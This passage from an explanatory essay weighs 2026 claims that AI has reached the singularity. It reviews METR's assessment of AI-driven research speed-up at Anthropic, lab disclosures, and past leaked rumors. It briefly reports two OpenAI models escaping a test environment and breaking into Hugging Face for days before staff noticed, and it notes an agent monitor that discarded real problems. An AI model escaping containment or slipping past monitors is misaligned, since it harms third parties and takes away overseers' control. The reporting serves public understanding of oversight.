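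Altman deserves some of the blame. He also said "This is the moment" in the interview, which does sound as if a threshold has been crossed, and anyone who tells a large audience that we are in the singularity can expect people to assume the best-known meaning of the word. The vagueness is also convenient for a company that sells AI, because enthusiasts can hear a historic announcement while skeptics who object can be told that he only meant gradual change.

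Other outlets were also vague. Byoviral's *Sam Altman says we are in the singularity* (2026) collected headlines in which the singularity was arriving, was here, or was beginning "after AI hack". In the hack, which OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier, two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Linking the two events made the hack look like Altman's evidence for the singularity.

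More details changed when outlets retold one another's stories. Al Jazeera's introduction includes a sentence about experts who disagree with Altman. That sentence is missing from the introduction of the copy republished by Dominican Republic Post, *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'* (2026), perhaps because Al Jazeera added it later. Digital Today (2026), a Korean outlet relaying a report by The Verge, wrote that Hassabis placed us at the "start" of the singularity instead of in its foothills. Translation could explain the change, but it affects the meaning, since being at the start implies that the singularity has begun and being in the foothills may not.

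In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* grouped Altman, Musk and Hassabis as "top AI architects" who say that AI has reached the threshold. It defines the singularity as when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, a lower bar than ABC's or Al Jazeera's. Only after the first paragraph, the article explains that the industry has not achieved full recursive self-improvement, since humans still choose the research goals and check the results.

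### Testing the replies

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity", then tried several definitions and argued that AI meets none of them. This approach is sensible, but the evidence is better for some definitions than for others.

The singularity claim is easiest to judge under the futurist Ray Kurzweil's definition, in which humans merge with AI through brain implants. That plainly hasn't happened. Another definition comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity and so can design even better machines. Marcus took ten tasks from an earlier bet about AGI and judged that current AI could do no more than two. His count is useful because other people can check it, but it predates the mathematical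 results of autumn 2026 and may now be too low. Marcus also pointed to companies that had cut staff because of AI and were quietly rehiring. This is evidence about what AI can do in ordinary businesses, but AI could be speeding up research inside a lab even if a bank still needs people to answer the phone.

Marcus argues against the idea of uncontrollable AI by pointing out that we can still switch it off. A human launched the test that led to the Hugging Face hack, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards were not in place. Brian Jackson of the research firm Info-Tech adds, in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that the models were pursuing a task people had assigned and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Both points make the hack weak evidence of a singularity. However, the ability to shut a model down is of limited use when people don't know they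 need to. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at Cambridge, told Al Jazeera that the attack went on for several days before OpenAI's team realized that the model had reached the open internet.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also rejected Altman's claim, but defined the singularity as AI so capable, and advancing so fast, that it transforms civilization in ways we can't control or predict, most likely through recursive self-improvement. Ó hÉigeartaigh said "We aren't there yet" and preferred Hassabis's "foothills", citing breakthroughs in mathematics, the automation of programming and new threats in cybersecurity. Altman would probably agree with most of that list. Their disagreement in July seems to have been mostly about the word "singularity", and partly about whether AI had begun rapidly designing its successors, which is hard for anyone outside a lab to check.

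The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), by Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, says the term has a precise meaning, set by the writer Vernor Vinge in 1993. By that definition, machine intelligence must exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself. "Precise" is too strong, because Marcus easily found other meanings.

Riemer and Peter argue that today's models can't improve themselves because their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are fixed after training. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. That is true, but recursive self-improvement works through successors, so a series of models could improve even if each one's weights stayed fixed. Their stronger point is the factual one that people still start and run the training and engineering loops in which models help. Its importance depends on how much of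 the thinking in those loops people do, since someone who only presses the start button is also "in the loop".

They also argue that AI can't "surpass" us because intelligence isn't a single scale on which humans and machines can be ranked. AI does beat people at some tasks and fail at others that any child can do. But their argument would hold equally well in a future where AI did all AI research, so it can't show that we weren't in the singularity in July 2026. Even without ranking overall intelligence, we can ask whether AI is better than people at improving AI.

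Skeptics' articles are republished too. Riemer and Peter's piece came from The Conversation. The university republished it, and Mapping Ignorance did the same a few days later as *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), so the three versions count as one source.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* offers a more promising test. If AI were rapidly improving AI, it should find ways to get more out of the same chips, so capability per unit of computation should rise steeply. The article concludes that OpenAI's own figures show the opposite. OpenAI's spending on running its models rose fourfold in 2025, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, fell from 40% to 33%.

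Those figures don't measure capability per unit of compute, because total spending also rises when more people use the product. The margin shows that costs rose from 60 cents to 67 cents per dollar of revenue, but that ratio also depends on prices. If OpenAI had halved its prices that year, a service that once sold for a dollar would now sell for 50 cents and cost about 34 cents to provide, so its cost would have fallen by 44% even as the margin got worse. The same article reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, matched GPT-5.6's score on a test of finding software flaws when it had three attempts, and cost less per run. That suggests capability was getting cheaper, but not that AI was the reason.

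A proper version of the test would pick a fixed level of performance, measure how much compute the best method needs to reach it each year, and look for a bend in the trend. Finding none would count against an explosion already well under way, but a bend would be harder to interpret, since good ideas from human researchers could also cause one. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Szczerba, who sees "no evidence" of a runaway cycle beyond human control and suggests a different sign: AI autonomy increasing faster than people's controls on it.

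### True and false news on Twitter

The reposting chain rewards whatever is newest, so it might favor falsehoods. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral studied this on Twitter (now X) in *The spread of true and false news online*. They traced about 126,000 retweet chains of stories that six fact-checking organizations had investigated. The chains involved some 3 million people between 2006 and 2017.

Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after allowing for the age, activity and following of the account that posted them. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Bots spread both kinds at the same rate, so people were responsible for the difference. The false stories were also less like the tweets that users had seen in the previous 60 days, and they drew more surprised replies. The researchers suggest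 that passing on something new makes a person look "in the know", which fairly describes what leak accounts offer, but they do not claim that novelty caused the retweets.

The 70% figure shouldn't be used as a rule for rumors about labs, because it comes from a very different collection of stories. Under such a rule, if a story was as likely to be true as false and people retweeted false ones 1.7 times as often, a retweeted story would have only a 37% chance of being true (1 ÷ 2.7). Politics was the largest category in the study, and false political news spread more readily than false news about science. The stories labeled true or false were also limited to those that fact-checkers could settle. A claim that a lab has finished a training run may go unsettled for months, and nobody can judge "we are in the singularity" until someone defines it. X has also changed since 2017. The study can't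 provide the odds that a post by leo is true, but it does give a reason not to treat popularity as a sign of truth.

### Bond yields around model releases

A retweet doesn't necessarily show that someone believes a claim, because retweeting is free and some people do it to make fun of the claim. Investors lose money when they are wrong, so economists have looked at US government bond prices for signs of what investors believe about AI.

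Suppose a bond pays $100 in ten years. At a yield of 4% a year, it costs $67.56 today. If higher demand raises its price to $68.21, the yield falls to 3.9%. In theory, yields should rise if investors start to expect a singularity, good or bad, because people who expect to be rich or dead in ten years have less reason to save.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found the opposite in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term bonds fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for AGI earlier. For the other 13, when the date moved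 later, the changes in yields were small enough to be chance.

To see whether chance could explain the overall result, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. Over 15 trading days on either side of a release, random dates produced results this extreme about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. Over 30 days the figure was 13%, which is not convincing. Leaving out any one date made little difference, even March 14, 2023, when GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. But leaving out certain groups of two or three dates made the main result statistically insignificant.

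It is harder to know what investors were thinking. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, an average release either lowers expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowers the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. But it would be odd for investors to expect less from AI because it is progressing faster. Alternatively, the gains might go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot and buy bonds, or AI might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

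In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) also notes that the earlier version of the study implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had together cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by three percentage points. Investors would have had to put that chance at 3% a year or more beforehand, or at least 26% over ten years, which seems high for the bond market. When Björkegren added models that anyone can download, yields rose around those releases, and the average effect of all 47 models was roughly zero. Björkegren also found that the effect did not vary consistently with the direction in which AGI forecasts had moved. So bond prices may contain some information about AI, but they are poor evidence that investors expect a singularity or have ruled one out.

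Even this careful study was misreported. MIT Sloan, the business school of the university where Andrews works, wrote in a summary that bond prices fell after model releases. In fact, yields fell, which means that bond prices rose.

Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a model release. Some outsiders already had access to certain models by then, so private knowledge or leaks may have reached traders, though the same pattern could have other causes. To test whether investors believe a particular rumor, researchers could look at prices around the date it first appeared, or at a prediction market, where people bet on one specific event. Björkegren mentions a market on the week of GPT-5's release that began to move four days before the launch. A market on whether the singularity has begun would be harder to settle than one on a release date, because it would first need a definition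 of the singularity.

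## What labs and auditors have disclosed about internal progress

Since the summer of 2026, outsiders have had better evidence of what labs have built than the guesses of bond traders. In August, Anthropic described a model that it was using and did not plan to release. In November, METR published the results of eleven weeks spent examining the pace of Anthropic's research. Google DeepMind has made two statements about its own pace that seem to conflict. The labs control nearly all of this evidence. As Anthropic has pointed out, public benchmarks measure what a model can do but not how much it speeds up work on the next one, so evidence of that speedup has to come from inside the labs.

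### How far ahead Model 2 was

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers two internal models, Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 is broadly similar to Claude Mythos 5, then the company's flagship. Model 2 is somewhat better, and staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating training data. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The company had no plans to release Model 2.

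Anthropic gave two measures of the improvement. One is CoBench, a set of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and development that its staff had already solved. The model has to work out the cause of each problem. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its whole research staff would score at least 85%. Model 2 solved about 56 more problems than Mythos 5 and would need to solve about 100 more to reach 85%.

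The other score comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which thezvi equates to roughly a month of progress. The margin of error was wide, according to 吕 (2026) in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The two measures rank the older models differently. Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview on the index but did worse on CoBench. This is odd because Anthropic excluded problems from CoBench that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which should have lowered Mythos Preview's score more than any other model's. With 449 problems, chance could explain the 4.5-point gap between those two models, but it is much less likely to explain Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5.

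Model 2 was probably about a month ahead in general ability and further ahead at the work Anthropic wanted it for. Thezvi suspects, plausibly, that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic didn't give an internal tool a full set of general skills. Thezvi also presumes that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes, because Anthropic compared its gains with the enormous jump to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic said only that the new jump was smaller, which doesn't establish how large it was.

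Axios reported that Anthropic was less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than of its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The problem isn't due only to secrecy, because it also affects public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that the skills most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

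A lab can also have a lead even when everybody has the same model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public. The number is a loose guess, but a lab that can run thousands of copies on one problem may get results that no customer could reproduce.

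### Reasons to keep a model inside

A model that a lab hasn't released isn't necessarily extraordinary, though rumors that a lab is "hiding" one often suggest it must be. Model 1 was about as capable as models Anthropic had already announced, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely even inside the company.

A lab may have ordinary reasons not to release a model. The model may be good at the lab's own tasks but mediocre at everything else, or it may cost more to run than customers would pay. 吕 cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced model for general customers, made up only 11.4% of business spending on the company's models, so a still more capable model might have found few buyers. The lab may also have a better version almost ready. Other reasons imply unusual ability, such as fear that the model is dangerous or would help competitors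 catch up. Thezvi thinks both are possible for Model 2. The decision not to release it fits all of these explanations, so by itself it is weak evidence for any of them.

吕 has a more cynical explanation for why Anthropic mentioned the model at all. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors who hear that it has a stronger model in reserve will think it is still ahead. Anthropic certainly had that incentive, but it is at best part of the explanation, because the same document contains admissions that would worry an investor. For almost a year, a setting meant for internal use had switched off the filter against dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors, along with the logging that might have revealed the mistake. A company that wanted only to advertise Model 2 could have left that out.

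### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. A model would cross it by doubling the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to help. Anthropic doesn't regard a doubling as a catastrophe in itself, but it worries about a later stage when the gains compound. It describes that stage as something like a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in effective scale within a year.

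Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

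The public version agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close and how uncertain that estimate was. People who imagine that insiders know a secret fact may miss undisclosed doubt like this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said those models could plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

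### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

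METR used Anthropic's index to compare how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated each unreleased model from when most employees could use it, which put internal and public models on one timeline. In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which makes its later progress look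 faster.

After weighing this against its other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee told them that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share.

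Whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace from AI alone, depends on how much the pace has risen. If it rose from 1 to 2, AI's 80% share of the increase would have brought it to 1.8, just short of the threshold. If it rose to 3, AI alone would have brought it to 2.6, well over the threshold, and if it rose to 1.3, to only 1.24. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's numbers are consistent with her view but don't prove it.

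According to Mowshowitz, the unreleased models raised Anthropic's estimate from the index only from about 1.7 to about 1.9. They were more useful as evidence that the change is lasting, because they kept scoring above the old trend. From public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress then returned to normal.

METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. The assessment therefore supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but not a rumor that AI has taken over that research.

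### What the redactions leave to trust

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR disclosed that the redactions included "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed these details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own.

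Mowshowitz reads METR as hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. METR's final judgment, around 2 with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising, is close to what the published index analyses give on their own. If the redacted evidence had pointed to something far more dramatic, METR's number would probably have differed more from the public one. However, little of the published evidence bears on the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, so readers mostly have to take METR's word for it.

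METR's judgment deserves considerable trust here. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. An evaluator willing to publish such criticism is probably not just repeating what the company tells it. METR's result also went against its team's expectations, since by Mowshowitz's account they had not thought they would find substantial acceleration.

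METR itself also disclosed several reasons for caution. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR depends on labs for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

The terms of outside reviews have varied a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it redacted nothing. An unredacted review can therefore rest on much less evidence than a heavily redacted one.

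### Why code grows faster than research

In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. METR estimated that the pace of progress had about doubled. All three numbers can be right because they measure different stages of the work.

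More code doesn't mean proportionally more research, partly because people using AI take on less valuable extra work, like the ten charting tools. One researcher METR interviewed said staff used to skip some experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them.

A common formula in economics shows how much this can matter. It multiplies the inputs to production, each raised to a power equal to its share of the work. If coding is a third of research and nothing else changes, eight times as much code gives twice as much research, since the cube root of 8 is 2. The gain is 2.8 times if coding is half of research, and only 1.5 times if it is a fifth. If AI also writes wordier code, so that eight times the lines do only four times as much, the gain when coding is a third of research falls to about 1.6 times.

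Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, made a more careful calculation from the same eightfold figure. On the assumption that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Code counts therefore have some value as evidence, but their meaning depends heavily on assumptions that outsiders can't check.

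An increase in researchers' output does not necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. Redwood Research defines a fourfold gain in output demandingly. The company would have to be just as happy to lose all its AI if its staff could instead work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and coding. Even then, experiments would have to wait for scarce chips.

In the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of around 40-fold, about ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. By October staff reported only a 12-fold gain, yet METR found that the pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. These figures are hard to reconcile. Anthropic may have overestimated how much the shortage of chips slows research, or the index may exaggerate progress. The polls are also too imprecise to rely on heavily.

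### Anthropic's measurements of AI's role

In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how its agents are overseen, and how it divides its compute. Outsiders had been asking about all three.

The share of research done by AI is the easiest of these to misread. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team does 400 hours of research a week, and its agents add checks that would have taken people another 1,200 hours. AI now does 75% of the work, but if the checks rarely change a decision, the research is hardly any faster. AI can speed up research more while doing only 5% of the work, if it finds the one bug that was holding up a training run.

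Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection is useful if the trend continues, but AI tends to take over the easiest parts of the work first, and the rest may go more slowly.

A measure of how much agent activity a lab monitors likewise may not show how many problems the monitors catch, so a lab could truthfully report that it monitors nearly everything and still miss a lot. The system in the August risk report has a second stage that filters out false alarms, and thezvi notes that this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also threw out most of the real problems.

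How a lab divides its compute is better evidence of its priorities than its statements are, because chips are expensive. But the reported split depends on how work is labeled, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its compute between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so readers have only the company's own account of the split.

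### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind seems to have given contradictory answers to the question METR asked about Anthropic. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on November 29, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

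Both could be true, because AI can be a major cause of progress without changing its rate. Suppose a lab's index used to rise by 10 points a year, all from human research and bigger training runs. Good ideas then get harder to find, so those sources give only 6 points, and help from AI gives the other 4. AI is now a major factor, but the index still rises by 10 points a year. The headline about Kavukcuoglu also refers to faster releases, but a lab that releases models twice as often, each with half the improvement, is not progressing any faster. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps to build its successors, which it can do while people steer most of the code.

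Google DeepMind's explanations for its progress may conflict. In October, it said Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the lab's trend because of more compute and organizational investment. If Kavukcuoglu's "recent gains" include Argon, the lab has given two explanations for the same result. But Kavukcuoglu may instead have been describing work done since the October report. The lab could clarify this by publishing its index for the models it has trained since then, along with its reasons for thinking that AI caused any change.

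The contrast with Anthropic could also be real. AI may have helped one lab more than the other, and METR's lower figure for all developers together is consistent with that. But each lab uses its own index, and nobody has published an assessment of Google DeepMind like METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### What the law makes labs disclose

Most of what Anthropic has revealed about Model 2 came out under its own rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the timing of risk reports, redactions and outside review. Anthropic can rewrite the policy, and the current version took effect on July 8, five weeks before the August report. That report lists changes to the threshold for automated research among the policy's recent revisions. Thezvi expects that if a lab's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find a way around it.

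The laws on internal models mainly require labs to inform officials. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires a developer to publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available to others, but not when it keeps the model inside the company. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives labs some reason to be careful about what they publish.

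Under SB 53, a lab doesn't have to tell the public that an internal model exists or how capable it is. The summaries are about catastrophic risk, so they might include little detail about a model that was excellent at mathematics and judged harmless. The absence of a public filing is therefore almost no evidence against a rumor. Officials could ask for more. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see the evidence METR saw.

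## Rumors of finished training runs compared with later disclosures

Outsiders can check a rumor about an internal model only when someone publishes more reliable information about that model, which may take months. This has now happened for a handful of well-known rumors. Most of them combined a true claim with one that was false or that nobody can confirm or rule out, so each claim needs to be scored separately.

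### Q* and the reasoning models

On November 22, 2023, five days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several of the company's researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters linked the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which some people at OpenAI saw as a possible breakthrough toward AGI. With a great deal of computing power, the model could solve certain math problems. These were only at grade-school level, but the model's success had made researchers optimistic.

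The sources were anonymous, and Reuters had not seen the letter or verified what Q* could do. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. When The Verge asked Altman about Q* a week later, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak". His wording suggests that the project was real but doesn't indicate how capable it was.

Commentators knew little more than the system's name. Some guessed that it combined Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning, with A*, a method for finding routes. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told people to ignore the flood of nonsense and guessed that OpenAI was working on planning, as other labs were. An anonymous document that spread online claimed that the system had broken a widely used form of encryption.

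In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed its Q* project Strawberry, and in September the company released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the o1 models to work through a problem at length before answering. On a 2024 mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 scored 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. Its accuracy also rose when OpenAI spent more computing power on training it or gave it longer to think, which fits the detail about computing power in the original report. The link between Q* and o1 rests mostly on Reuters' sources, but o1 matches the original report well because it used a new method that greatly improved AI's performance in mathematics.

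People had reason to be skeptical in 2023. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on a standard set of grade-school math problems that March, so the leaked result did not seem new. The model's method and rate of improvement presumably mattered more, but the leak included almost no information about either. OpenAI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad also came from a reasoning model, so people who dismissed the grade-school result missed something important.

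Later disclosures gave much less support to the larger claims. Nothing about o1 suggested that Q* had been close to AGI in 2023 or a threat to humanity. Many people also took the report to mean that Q* had caused Altman's firing, although Reuters' sources had described the letter as one item on a longer list of grievances. OpenAI's summary of an outside law firm's review, published in March 2024, attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about safety or the pace of development as causes. OpenAI commissioned that review and published only the summary, but no better evidence has since linked Q* to the firing.

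### The strawberry account

After Reuters published the name Strawberry, it became an easy subject for anonymous accounts. The most successful was iruletheworldmo, which filled its posts on X with strawberry emojis. In August 2024 it promised that a new architecture (the network's basic design) would be announced at 10 a.m. Pacific time on August 13, and that the singularity would begin.

Altman had posted a photograph of strawberries a few days earlier, and when he replied to one of the account's posts, followers treated the reply as confirmation. But a chief executive can joke with an account without vouching for it, and a company gains from the attention even if whoever runs the account knows nothing.

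On August 13 OpenAI published a cleaned-up version of a coding benchmark but announced no new architecture. When OpenAI released o1-preview a month later, it credited the model's abilities to reinforcement learning and longer thinking, not to a new architecture.

The account deserves little credit for the release of a model known as Strawberry soon afterwards, because Reuters had already reported in July that OpenAI was working on one. The account added a date, an architecture and a claim about the singularity, all of which were wrong. Giving a date at least made the error easy to see. An account that promises something huge "soon" can never fail so clearly, and followers may mistake that for a better record.

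### The scaling wall of late 2024

Three months later, on November 9, 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some researchers thought it wasn't reliably better at coding. Bloomberg then reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of the companies' hopes. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and was known as a strong believer in ever larger training runs, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off.

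The reporting relied largely on unnamed insiders, as the Q* story had, but Sutskever spoke on the record. All of it concerned pretraining, but commentators turned it into the much broader claim that AI had hit a wall. Gary Marcus, who had predicted diminishing returns for years, said they were now confirmed. Altman's reply on X, "there is no wall", was an equally broad claim.

In February 2025 OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. OpenAI reported that it scored 38% on a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 31% for GPT-4o and 61% for o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model. GPT-4.5 was so expensive to run that OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers that July. The leak about Orion was substantially right, since a very large training run had given a modest improvement at a high price.

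The headlines were wrong that AI had hit a wall. In December 2024, weeks after the reports, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that solved about 25% of the problems on a very hard mathematics benchmark where earlier models had managed about 2%. Labs had found another way to turn computing power into ability, and the insiders quoted in November were describing only one. A reader would have done well to accept the reports about Orion without applying them to AI as a whole.

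The belief that "AI is hitting a wall" lasted long after the evidence stopped supporting it. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi in *AI #162*, thought in spring 2026 that it was still the most common belief among the governments of middle powers, and that one disappointing release would revive it among American elites who had dropped it. A real disappointment at one lab and an audience that would like AI to go away are enough for a rumor of slowdown to spread, even if nobody makes up inside information.

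### What leaked about Mythos

In March 2026, a rumor circulated that a large training run had finished and that the result was about twice as good as expected. It was unclear what was being measured or whose expectations the result had beaten. Andrew Curran, who comments on AI news on X, inferred from the rumor that there had been an architectural breakthrough.

Much better evidence appeared on March 26, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in a searchable public data store. In the draft, Anthropic said it had finished training Claude Mythos, "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". It described the model as part of a new tier, larger and more expensive than Opus, with "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning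 and cybersecurity. The draft had headings and a publication date, which suggested it was almost ready to publish. When asked, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers and called it "a step change".

This confirmed the first part of the rumor, that Anthropic had a new model and thought it was unusually good. It was still unclear whether the model was finished, because training was complete according to the draft, but the spokesperson said "we're developing" the model. Both could be true if pretraining was over and post-training was not. Nolan's report of the draft includes nothing about a new architecture or results being twice what anyone expected.

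The leak was much more likely an accident than a publicity stunt. Files uploaded through Anthropic's publishing software were public unless somebody changed a setting. The same store held nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including one about a private retreat for European chief executives and another whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, which a company staging a leak would have had no reason to include. Some people still wondered whether the leak was deliberate, since the publicity was useful. Latent Space (2026) put "leaked" in quotation marks and observed that a master tactician preparing to sell shares could hardly have found a better story.

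Peter Wildeford's reaction, which thezvi quotes at length, was among the calmer ones. Wildeford thought Mythos was probably a larger pretraining run followed by similar post-training, complained of "a lot of hyperventilating", and considered it too early to change any forecasts. Wildeford also thought Anthropic held back every frontier model in the same way when it considered the model dangerous. That underestimated how unusual this case was, because Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without putting the model on general sale. Wildeford's advice to wait for numbers was still sound, since the draft had given hardly any.

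### Whether Mythos was "twice as good"

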